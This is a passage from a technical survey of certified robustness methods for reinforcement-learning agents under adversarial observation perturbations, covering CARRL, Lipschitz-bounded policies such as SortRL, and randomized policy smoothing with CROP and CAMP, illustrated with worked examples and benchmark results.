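The better the training works, the less CARRL can improve the policy. If one action has the highest Q-value in every state in the box, it also has the highest minimum, so the exact worst-case rule and the ordinary rule choose the same action. On Pong, where SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation had a certification rate of 100%, the exact rule would not have changed any actions. It could change some on RoadRunner, where more than half of the steps had no certificate.

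The closest experiment is by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Like CARRL, their agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, but it estimates that value from sample points instead of proving a bound. It also remembers earlier readings, which shrinks the set of possible states. Suppose one reading puts a car between 9 and 11, and the car then moves forward by 1, to between 10 and 12. If the next reading puts it between 11.5 and 13.5, it must be between 11.5 and 12. CARRL discards the first reading and considers the full range from 11.5 to 13.5. Using the earlier reading requires a model of how the car moves, which CARRL doesn't need.

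Venkatesh and colleagues trained two kinds of Q-network on attacked experience, one with worst-case values in its training targets and one with ordinary targets. They tested each network with both rules on a small map with a gold cell and two bombs. The table gives the average return over five training runs, under an attack that is matched to the rule in use and tries 32 false observations at each step.

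| Training target | Ordinary rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case values | −15.4 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary values | −17.0 | 1.9 |

Nearly all of the robustness came from the worst-case rule. Training on worst-case values did help on a simpler grid with 500 runs, where it raised the average of each run's lowest return from −848 to −744 under that rule. Under the ordinary rule, both networks averaged below −950. Neither network was trained with SA-DQN's or RADIAL's certified losses, so these results are only indirect evidence about combining CARRL with them.

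A cart-pole test was closer to CARRL's setting because it used an ordinary network without further training. At ε = 0.05, the worst-case rule kept the maximum return of 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful observations, while the ordinary rule scored 291 and 300, respectively. Across the three tasks, the worst-case rule took 2.3 to 34 times as long as the ordinary rule to choose an action.

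On the map, Venkatesh and colleagues also tested a version without memory, which scored −26 under attack, worse than the ordinary agent's −21. This does not show that CARRL would fail there, because the version without memory had also learned different Q-values. Even with exact readings and the ordinary rule, those Q-values led to a return of only 0.6, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent.

### From Q-values to real returns

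CARRL's lower bound applies only to the network's estimate of an action's value, which can be too high. The estimate can also be too low, and one state in the box where the network greatly underestimates a good action can be enough to rule that action out. Lütjens and colleagues think such errors partly explain why the robot flees from the other agent, since a large box contains states unlike any the network was trained on.

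Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal Q-values, but they also consider a network whose Q-values are all within α of the optimal ones. Subtracting α from every lower bound makes the bounds valid for the optimal values and keeps the actions in the same order, so the agent's choice does not change, but the limit on its loss increases by 2α. In the crossing example, α = 1 would raise the limit from 4.5 to 6.5. α is usually unknown for a trained network, and Everett and colleagues call ensuring convergence a major open problem.

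The bound would not guarantee the return even if the Q-values were correct, because Q-values are calculated as if all observations after the first action were exact. If the attack continues, the next observation is false too, and CARRL again chooses the cautious action. Suppose braking is worth 4.8 because the car can wait one step and then drive on. If the next reading is just as uncertain, the car may brake again for the same reason. It could stand at the crossing forever and earn nothing, even though the lower bound was 4.5 at every step.

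Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar failure on a simpler grid, without any attack. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the gold gives 10. A network trained with ordinary targets earned an average of 7.45 under the ordinary rule and −732 under the worst-case rule. Under the worst-case rule, the agent was still moving around at the 1,000-step limit in 73.5% of episodes. Its position was usually uncertain among three or four cells, some of which were next to the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues think this uncertainty was too large for such a small map, but they have not tested a larger one. They suggest using the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or the best two actions have similar values.

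Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with perfect Q-values could still stop or run away if every action might lead to a collision, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Everett and colleagues regard the Q-value as a first step toward accounting for an action's future effects and leave defenses against an adversary that plans several steps ahead to later work.

Too much caution can also lower a guarantee on the return itself. In 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates, Li and colleagues trained risk-averse agents and computed lower bounds on their performance over whole episodes. Some risk aversion raised the bounds, but increasing it further eventually lowered them because the policies became too conservative.

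## SortRL and other Lipschitz policies

At every step, CARRL must pass a box of possible states through the network. A policy network with a known Lipschitz constant doesn't need this calculation, because its design limits how fast its outputs can change. The agent can compute each step's certificate from the network's outputs for a single observation.

### A certificate from the score gap

A function f is L-Lipschitz if every pair of inputs satisfies

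‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If L = 3, an input change of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.3.

Suppose a policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. If every score is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size ε can lower the top score by at most Lε and raise any other by at most Lε. The action stays the same as long as 2Lε is less than the gap between the two highest scores, which gives a certified radius of gap/(2L). With scores of 2.0 and 1.4 and L = 3, the radius is 0.6/6 = 0.1, and a perturbation of that size could bring both scores to 1.7.

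A small L doesn't help if the gap is also small. For example, dividing all scores by ten divides both L and the gap by ten, so the radius stays the same.

Using a single constant for all inputs and outputs can also make the certified radius smaller than necessary. In the small network from the introduction, Q₁ changes up to six times as fast as the input and Q₂ up to twice as fast, so L = 6 covers both. At x = 1 the gap between Q₁ and Q₂ is 1, and the certified radius is 1/12, or about 0.083. Separate intervals certified a radius of 0.125, and the true limit is 0.25.

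Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Designers avoid this by building the network from layers with known constants. The product of these constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a stack to learn functions that help prove a controller stable. Policy smoothing instead uses random noise to obtain a Lipschitz bound on the expected return.

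### SortRL's network

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduces a policy called SortRL for tasks with a finite list of actions. Its main layers come from an image classifier called SortNet. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input, takes the absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then sums them with the fixed weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Training changes only the biases.

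Nie and colleagues set ρ = 0.3, so the first three weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063. If the absolute values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.4 + 0.063 × 0.2, or about 0.517.

None of these operations can increase the largest change among the inputs. Adding a bias leaves differences unchanged, and taking absolute values cannot increase them. Sorting two lists never increases the largest difference between matching entries. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so the weighted sum changes by less than the largest change in any entry. If each input changes by at most ε, so does every neuron, and therefore every action score. The score function is thus 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and the certified radius is half the score gap.

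For images, the choice of norm greatly affects the score gap needed to certify an action. SortRL receives Atari frames of 84 × 84 pixels. If every pixel changes by 1/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 1/255, but its Euclidean (ℓ2) length is 84 times as large, about 0.33. A network with 1-Lipschitz scores in the ℓ2 norm would need a gap of about 0.66 to certify the action against this perturbation, while SortRL needs a gap of 2/255, or about 0.008.

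For video games, Nie and colleagues add two ordinary linear layers after the six sorting layers so that the network can represent more complicated policies, and they use IBP to keep the added layers robust. This can take little compute, because the sorting layers already guarantee that each of their outputs moves by at most ε, and IBP only has to propagate that bound through the linear layers. However, the paper's proof covers only the sorting layers, and its formula for the action certification rate uses only the final score gap. The formula is therefore valid for the game networks only if the added layers do not amplify changes.

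### Learning from a teacher

SortRL is difficult to train directly by reinforcement learning. Its neurons never output negative numbers, so their outputs grow from layer to layer unless the network subtracts each layer's average output. These averages keep shifting during training because the agent reaches new kinds of states.

Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary DQN or PPO agent as a teacher. They record the teacher's actions on 100,000 game frames, or 50,000 states for simpler control tasks, and train SortRL to imitate those actions. SortRL learns from this fixed set of examples, collected without an adversary, whereas the student in RS-DQN played the game itself.

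The loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary classification error, with the teacher's action as the label. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores to reduce this error, so a learned factor rescales them inside the loss without changing which action the agent chooses. The second part increases the score gap, but only when SortRL already scores the teacher's action highest and the gap is below a threshold θ. For games, θ is 2.2ε, slightly more than the 2ε that a certificate requires. Training starts with most of the emphasis on the first part and gradually shifts it to the second.

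Because of the condition on the second part, training never reinforces an action that differs from the teacher's, whereas SA-DQN's penalty protects whichever action the network currently prefers. SortRL's score still depends on the quality of the teacher. On BankHeist at ε = 5/255, it scored 1,318 after learning from an ordinary DQN agent and 1,341 after learning from a RADIAL agent.

### SortRL's scores and certificates

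Nie and colleagues compared the agents' scores under a ten-step gradient attack. The scores differed little at ε = 1/255. On RoadRunner, for example, SortRL scored 44,596, about the same as the other three. They differed much more at ε = 5/255. Each entry below gives the score at 5/255, followed by the action certification rate at 1/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
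| Freeway | 27.7 / 100% | 29.1 / 99.8% | 21.1 / 99.9% | 33.9 / 99.9% |
| RoadRunner | 3,350 / 60.2% | 23,820 / 99.4% | 3,490 / 98.4% | 40,905 / 99.98% |
| Pong | −19.8 / 100% | 21.0 / 89.5% | −20.7 / 59.1% | 21.0 / 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,130 / 97.6% | 1,183 / 98.2% | 1,094 / 96.8% | 1,318 / 99.7% |

SortRL's clean scores on these games were either higher than the ordinary DQN agent's or at most 0.2% lower. It lost a little clean return on two simpler tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander.

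The scores at 5/255 partly reflect differences in training. SA-DQN and RADIAL trained with perturbations of 1/255, while SortRL's threshold depends on the largest perturbation it is meant to resist. A fairer comparison is with BCL, which trains agents on attacks of increasing strength. Nie and colleagues ran this comparison with more attacks, including one with 30 gradient steps. On RoadRunner, the best BCL agent scored higher than SortRL at 5/255 (42,490 against 39,924) and 10/255 (37,865 against 35,297), but SortRL scored higher at 15/255 (32,433 against 25,325).

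These additional attacks also lowered RADIAL's RoadRunner score at 5/255 from 23,820 to 7,195, while SortRL lost only about 1,000 points. But all the attacks follow gradients, and SortRL's gradients may be a poor guide for an attacker because each neuron puts almost all its weight on a few inputs. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning might do more damage. The paper reports the certification rate only at 1/255. Rates at 3/255 and 5/255 would be stronger evidence and take almost no extra computation, because the score gap at each step gives a certified radius.

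### The same bound, different layers

Barbara and colleagues also bound the network's global Lipschitz constant by design, but in the ℓ2 norm. They trained PPO agents on Pong with four kinds of layers and several values of the bound γ.

The best-known method, spectral normalization, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This makes each layer 1-Lipschitz, but the product of the layers' constants can greatly overstate how much the whole network stretches a change in its input. Suppose one layer doubles only the first coordinate and the next doubles only the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together at most double a change. A network that must keep this product low may therefore end up much smoother than the bound requires.

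Sandwich layers use a tighter bound that accounts for the activation function as well as the weights. Individual weight matrices can stretch their inputs by a factor of more than 1, as long as the complete layer does not. The table shows the average performance of the two designs over four training runs. The last column gives the smallest ℓ2 attack that made the Sandwich agent lose.

| Bound γ | Clean score, spectral normalization | Clean score, Sandwich | Attack needed to beat Sandwich |
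|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | 17.5 | 183 |
| 10 | −19.4 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| 20 | −18.7 | 20.2 | 99 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 58 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 43 |

An unconstrained network scored 20.1 and lost to an attack of size 19.5. With γ = 10, the Sandwich agent withstood attacks about ten times as large, with almost no loss in clean score. For ℓ∞ attacks, it withstood about five times the size that the unconstrained network could. At γ = 5, clean score and robustness were both lower, though Barbara and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more training.

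The spectrally normalized networks were much less sensitive than their Lipschitz bound γ allowed. At γ = 20, the steepest change that a search could find was only 6.05. But being closer to the bound does not guarantee good performance. At γ = 10, a network with Cayley layers reached 8.99 and the Sandwich network only 6.90, yet the Sandwich agent had the higher clean score and was harder to attack successfully.

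These results come from attacks. Barbara and colleagues do not report how many actions the bounds certify, although the score gaps would give a radius for each step. If the score vector has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of γ, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·γ per unit of change in the input, so the radius is gap/(√2·γ).

Spectral normalization has done better on robots. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) used it in place of a penalty on the policy's gradients. In simulation and on a real humanoid robot, spectral normalization performed about as well as the penalty and needed much less GPU memory during training.

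### Penalties that encourage smoothness

Many other methods add a smoothness penalty to the training loss without fixing a Lipschitz constant. This penalty can make a policy much less sensitive, but it gives no guarantee for observations that did not occur in training.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) introduced SR²L, which uses a gradient search to find a nearby state where the action changes most, then penalizes the change. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the return fell much more slowly under random and adversarial disturbances than with ordinary training. SR²L is close to SA-PPO with gradient search, and neither offers a certificate.

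Most later penalties are meant to stop robots from jittering, which wears out their motors. CAPS, from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), penalizes the difference between actions at consecutive time steps, and the difference between the action at a state and the action at a random point near it. A random point is seldom the worst one, so CAPS protects less well against an adversary than a search for the worst point does. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that most of the smoothing in the CAPS experiments came from the term for consecutive steps, which doesn't involve false observations.

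In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) object that randomly generated neighbors may not resemble states the robot reaches. Their method, ASAP, treats states as similar if they can follow the same previous state, and trains the policy to take its average action across them. In one test on Hopper, fine-tuning with this idea lowered a measure of jitter from 0.857 to 0.712, while the return rose slightly from 3,330 to 3,478. This is a sensible way to reduce jitter, but an adversary can show the agent observations that could never have followed the previous state, and ASAP does not train on them.

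*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) changes the network itself. It uses the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, to limit how sharply the action responds. The network adapts this limit to each state. A certificate for all observations within ε would need the largest Lipschitz constant anywhere in that region, which may exceed the value at the observed state.

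The successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a penalty on the Jacobian, which only encourages a low Lipschitz constant. It also adds a layer that learns which frequencies in the observations carry useful information and suppresses the rest. The resulting policy drove a small real vehicle smoothly. The layer filters out ordinary sensor noise, but an adversary could put the perturbation into the frequencies that the layer keeps.

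### When good control is abrupt

A small Lipschitz constant is a problem for the car in front of a pillar because the car must switch abruptly between steering left and right. Suppose the steering command ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and has a constant of 4 per meter of sideways position. The command then needs at least half a meter to change from full left to full right, and somewhere in between it is zero and the car drives into the pillar. Raising the constant to 40 can narrow this zone to 5 centimeters, but a position error of 3 centimeters can then change the command by 1.2 instead of 0.12.

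Barbara and colleagues studied an example of this conflict, in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy reverses the torque abruptly at certain angles and speeds. With γ = 4, the Sandwich policy smoothed these reversals and still earned −157, close to the unconstrained policy's −153. It kept the pendulum upright despite an attack of size 0.11 or a delay of 0.1 seconds, either of which made the unconstrained policy fail. Lowering γ to 3 hurt performance, probably because no network with a constant that small could represent a good policy. Between γ = 3 and the unconstrained policy, robustness fell steadily as γ increased.

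The conflict is less severe when the agent chooses from a list of actions. The scores for "left" and "right" can change gradually while the choice between them changes abruptly, so the agent never has to steer straight ahead. The certified radius still shrinks to zero where the choice changes.

A policy whose action scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still choose the best action in every state if states that require different actions are always at least 2ε apart. For example, each action's score could be the negative distance to the nearest state where that action is best. These scores are 1-Lipschitz, the best action scores 0, and every other action scores −2ε or less, so each of these states has a certified radius of at least ε. This helps explain why SortRL loses so little on Atari, where frames that require different actions usually differ by far more than 1/255 in some pixel.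 A real network may still fail to learn such scores.

Abrupt behavior can also be a learned mistake. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple tracking task in which the ideal action equals the state, so the best policy is a straight line. But ordinary training produced policies that jumped between extremes, and CAPS brought them much closer to the line. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) attributes these extremes to errors in the value estimates the policy learns from. In such cases, a smaller Lipschitz constant can improve both robustness and clean return.

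Since the right amount of smoothness varies between states, several researchers prefer local limits. *L2C2* (2022) proposed a penalty that adapts the size of the region in which actions should be similar. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* points out that hard local limits would be infeasible, because there are too many regions and each needs its own constant. In *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a network learn how strongly to smooth its response in each state, since constant heavy smoothing would delay reactions that must be fast. In a vehicle-tracking task with noisy observations, their policy preserved performance while its actions fluctuated 81.7% less than those of an ordinary network.

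Local limits don't remove the risk at the pillar. If the constant is 2 on an open road and 40 in front of the pillar, a 3-centimeter error can change the steering by 0.06 on the road and by 1.2 at the pillar, where a wrong turn is most dangerous. Limits can also differ between measurements. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid policies typically used the same limit in every direction. With separate limits, a robot could react sharply to a reliable tilt sensor and only weakly to a noisy joint-speed reading.

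## Policy smoothing, CROP and CAMP

A Lipschitz policy limits how far a perturbation can move the agent's action scores, but it does not directly bound how much an attack can reduce the return. Adding random noise to every observation can provide that bound. With enough noise, a small shift by an adversary is hard to distinguish from the noise, so the adversary cannot make good episodes much rarer. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) turned this idea into a certificate that works for any policy and any environment.

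### Bounding the return of noisy episodes

At each step, the agent adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its observation, then passes the result to an ordinary policy network. To certify the agent, a tester runs many such episodes without an attack and counts how often the return reaches some threshold, such as a win in Pong. Suppose this happens with probability p. Under attack, the probability is still at least

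Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The adversary's budget τ limits the Euclidean length of all its perturbations in the episode taken together, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, let p = 0.9 and σ = τ = 0.2. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting τ/σ = 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is about 0.61. An agent that wins 90% of its noisy games without an attack therefore wins at least 61% of them against any adversary with this budget.

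The same formula also bounds the expected return, because in a game with whole-number scores, this return is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each score. The table shows this bound for a game worth up to 3 points, with τ = σ.

| Score | Probability without attack | Guaranteed probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| At least 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
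| Expected return | 2.49 | 1.75 |

In practice, the tester only has estimates of these probabilities and must lower them to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for general scores lowers each one by about 0.014. Even an agent that won all 10,000 games would count as winning with probability 0.986, and its guarantee would fall to one half at τ = 2.2σ. (Methods that bound whole trajectories deterministically avoid this sampling error.)

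This proof allows the agent's actions to change under attack, unlike a proof built from per-step certificates. It also applies to continuous actions because it uses only the returns. However, it covers the average return over many episodes, so a single episode can still end badly.

### An adversary that reacts to the noise

Researchers had already used the same formula for image classifiers, where the proof is simpler. The noisy versions of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, and an attack only shifts its center, so the proof only has to compare two Gaussians.

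During an episode, the adversary can learn about earlier noise from the agent's actions and use this to choose later perturbations. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent's first action reveals whether the noise at that step was positive. The adversary could then shift the second observation only when that noise was positive. This would move only half of the joint distribution over the two observations, so the distribution would no longer be Gaussian and the classifier proof would not apply.

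Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that an adversary that reacts to earlier steps does not lower the worst-case bound. They first show that choosing perturbations at random doesn't help the adversary, since some non-random choice does at least as much harm. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the history up to a step is fixed, the remaining noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends on the size of the remaining perturbation, not on its direction or how the adversary divides it between steps. The adversary can therefore move the whole remaining budget one step earlier without changing the worst case.

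Repeating this argument leads to a "structured adversary", which uses all of τ on one coordinate of the first observation and then does nothing. Its perturbation is fixed in advance, so the noise after the attack is again a Gaussian with a shifted center. The formula follows from the event that such a shift makes least likely, which is that the shifted coordinate stays below a fixed limit.

The structured adversary, which changes one pixel in the first frame, is the worst case only for a particular combination of game and policy, and it would hardly ever be the best attack on a real agent. Kumar and colleagues construct such a combination using a single-step game in which the agent earns the reward only if the perturbed coordinate is below the limit. The bound is exact for this game, so no one can improve the formula without using information about the environment.

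### One budget for the whole episode

Because τ is a total, it cannot be compared directly with a per-step ε. Spread evenly over the 200 steps of a cart-pole episode, τ = 0.2 allows a perturbation of only about 0.014 per step. An attack that shifts all four coordinates by 0.075 at every step, as the one in the CARRL test can, would total about 2.1 over 200 steps.

The difference is even larger for images. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single brightness level takes a budget of 0.33, so an adversary with τ = 0.4 can do this to only one frame. Doing it to 250 frames would take a budget of 5.2. However, an adversary with a total budget can use all of it at the moment the ball reaches the paddle, which a per-step limit may rule out.

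Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on cart-pole, Mountain Car, a 250-step version of Freeway and a single round of Pong, which usually lasts about 100 steps. The Atari games occasionally repeated the agent's last action at random, because otherwise an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore every observation. The agents were trained and tested with noise, and each certificate came from 10,000 episodes.

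On cart-pole and one-round Pong, the certified return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack. The attack used its budget only at steps when a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's return. A similar attack on the smoothed agents reduced their return much less than the certificates allowed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. The attacker averaged over 128 noise samples but did not have access to the noise the agent would draw next.

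The method failed on a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The bound has to allow for games in which one early perturbation affects all later rewards, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent. To do the same damage in every round, an adversary needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise that the agent can tolerate does not grow with it, so the certificate becomes useless in long games.

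### CROP's certificates for actions and returns

Wu and colleagues developed CROP at about the same time. It assumes an adversary that can perturb the observation at every step by up to ε in the Euclidean norm, and it can certify single actions as well as returns.

To certify an action, CROP averages the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes any bounded function Lipschitz, so the gap between the two highest averages determines a certified radius. Let v₁ and v₂ be these averages, rescaled so that the network's outputs range from 0 to 1. The radius is

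r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)].

With σ = 0.1, v₁ = 0.7 and v₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.026, or 0.023 after allowing for sampling error. If the gap between v₁ and v₂ is below about 0.024, the sampling error is too large to certify any radius. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so increasing σ eventually shrinks the radius.

The true range of a network's Q-values is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from sample episodes and clip the network's outputs to that range. The certificate remains valid for the modified network. Each decision required 10,000 network evaluations, which took 2 to 9 seconds, too slow for an agent to play in real time.

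CROP's "global smoothing" certifies returns from noisy episodes, as policy smoothing does. An adversary who uses ε at each of H steps has a total budget of ε√H. The median return under attack is then at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the return without an attack. Over 500 steps, this is the 13th percentile for ε = σ/20 and about the first for ε = σ/10.

Wu and colleagues warn that their proof assumes noise known in advance and does not cover adaptive adversaries. However, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula when τ = ε√H and does cover such adversaries, so the percentile bound holds against them too. CROP also has a bound on the mean return, but Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use. At ε√H = σ, it subtracts 80% of the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns.

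The third certificate is a lower bound on an episode's actual return, not just on the mean or median return. It requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state. For each action at each state, CROP computes how large a perturbation must be before the agent might take that action instead of its preferred one. A search then follows every action that is possible at the given ε, and the lowest return on any branch is the bound. To certify larger perturbations, the search raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible.

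If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch once its return reaches the lowest value found so far, but the number of branches can still grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues limited Atari episodes to 200 steps and cart-pole and highway episodes to 10, yet some searches took a few hours and others four to five days.

The bound's confidence also falls as the number of attackable states grows. Each state's certificate holds with probability 1 − α, so a search with N attackable states has a combined confidence of (1 − α)^N. At α = 0.05, the value Wu and colleagues use for single states, the confidence is 60% for ten attackable states. A smaller α would largely solve this. At α = 0.0001, the confidence stays above 90% for 1,000 states, while the margin for sampling error rises only from 1.2% to 2.1% of the range of Q-values.

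### Nine agents compared

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine kinds of agent, testing six on Pong and Freeway and all nine on cart-pole and the simulated highway. None of the agents was trained to maximize CROP's certificates.

On Freeway, the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents kept their scores even with noise of σ = 4, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. RADIAL had the largest certified radii for σ up to 1, where its radius peaked at about 1.6. The SA-DQN agents' radii kept growing with more noise and exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4. Agents trained on ordinary, slightly noisy or attacked frames scored lower as noise increased, and their radii hardly grew. Training on small worst-case perturbations evidently also prepared SA-DQN and RADIAL for much larger random ones.

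Pong was harder to certify. SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the largest radii, and most agents needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The tree search found a positive lower bound only for small σ and small ε.

The radii on Pong were largest as the ball approached the agent's paddle, when one action is much better than the others and the Q-values are far apart. They were small just after the ball had left play, when the choice of action hardly matters. A low action certification rate can therefore overstate the danger, because many of the uncertified steps may be harmless.

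For some agents, the tree search's lower bound equaled the return under a ten-step gradient attack over a wide range of ε. No attack can then lower the return further, so the worst-case return from that starting state is known exactly. Other agents had the same return under attack but very different certificates, so attacks alone would not have distinguished them.

### CAMP: training for a larger radius

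Training with Gaussian noise helps an agent to cope with the noise, but the loss does not directly reward a large certified radius. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, added a term that does. (CAMP stands for certified-radius-maximizing policy.)

The certified radius for a return has no simple formula to optimize. A tester finds it by binary search, using the results of thousands of games. Wang and colleagues replace it with a quantity that training can change at each step. A perturbation lowers the return only if it changes some of the agent's actions, so they try to make each action harder to change. Their radius for a single step is CROP's formula applied to the average Q-values of an optimal policy. A larger gap between the two best actions gives a larger radius, so CAMP penalizes small gaps with a hinge loss:

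λ · max{0, η − [Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂)]},

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions the network ranks first and second, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If η = 2 and the gap is 0.8, the loss is 1.2λ. Wang and colleagues set η to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch. Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, this loss uses randomly perturbed observations and does not search for the worst one.

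Adding the hinge loss to ordinary DQN training made the network overestimate its Q-values. A network can widen the gap by raising the top Q-value, and that inflated value then enters the training targets for other states. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a second network. The reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations through ordinary training, without the hinge loss. The primary network is trained with the hinge loss and learns to match the reference network's relative preferences between actions. They also use the reference network to check that the action ranked first is better than the second, so that training does not reinforce a mistake.

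RS-DQN also separates the robust network from the one that estimates values. In CAMP, the two networks take turns collecting experience and store it separately. For Atari games, Wang and colleagues first train the reference network for 10 million steps, copy it to create the primary network, and then train the primary network for another million steps while the reference stays fixed.

The experiments with CAMP covered cart-pole, the simulated highway, Freeway, one-round Pong and Bank Heist. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy games and the method of Kumar and colleagues. CAMP had higher certified returns than training with Gaussian noise alone in all five environments. The largest improvement was on a version of cart-pole in which the agent sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0.

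The improvement on Atari games was smaller. On Freeway, it was most noticeable for budgets between 0.15 and 0.4, which are barely enough to change every pixel in one frame by one brightness level. The baseline also performed differently from the agents of Kumar and colleagues, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used another software library and scaled the pixels differently. CAMP's gains are therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same experiments.

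CAMP roughly doubled the training time in most environments. The table gives the time in hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics card.

| Environment | Gaussian noise | CAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, five observations | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Highway | 7.00 | 13.78 |
| Pong, one round | 12.73 | 27.91 |
| Freeway | 14.60 | 29.75 |
| Bank Heist | 19.63 | 20.11 |

The hinge loss is a surrogate for the certified radius of the return. It uses the network's own ranking of actions, while the theorem behind it assumes an optimal policy. If the surrogate is poor, the certified return will be low but still valid, because the certificates come entirely from the games played after training.

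Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest gap between the two best Q-values across 10,000 games of cart-pole. It was zero for the baselines and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. They interpret this as evidence of greater worst-case robustness, but a gap this small would give almost no protection at that step. CAMP's advantage more likely comes from wider gaps at other steps, since the certificate for the return does not require every action to stay the same.

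### What the noise costs in reward

The guarantee depends on τ/σ, so doubling the noise would double the certified budget if the agent played equally well. But noise hides information that the agent needs. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games with σ = 0.2 and 70% with σ = 0.4. The table gives the guaranteed chance of winning.

| Noise | No attack | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
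| σ = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The larger σ gives a better guarantee only against the stronger adversary, and it makes the agent play worse in every game, including those without an attack. Training can reduce this loss in performance. If the agent won 80% of its games with σ = 0.4, its guarantee at τ = 0.2 would be 0.63, slightly better than with the smaller σ.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that existing smoothed agents had low clean returns and that earlier work had overestimated their robustness. They developed a stronger attack on smoothed agents and two training methods, S-DQN for discrete actions and S-PPO for continuous ones. Under the strongest attack, S-DQN earned 2.52 times the reward of the best earlier smoothed agents and 2.70 times that of the best robust agents without smoothing. For S-PPO, the ratios were 1.80 and 1.58. Such ratios can look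 large when the older agents score close to zero, and they don't show how much clean return the new agents keep.

The stronger attack supports Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that their own attack may have been too weak. Wang and colleagues describe the approach in *Breaking the Barrier* as smoothing with denoising, which removes some of the noise before the policy chooses an action. Denoising need not invalidate a certificate, because the proof allows any processing after the agent adds the noise. This generality has also helped researchers extend smoothing to groups of agents and to poisoned training data.

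### Optimizing the bound and avoiding risk

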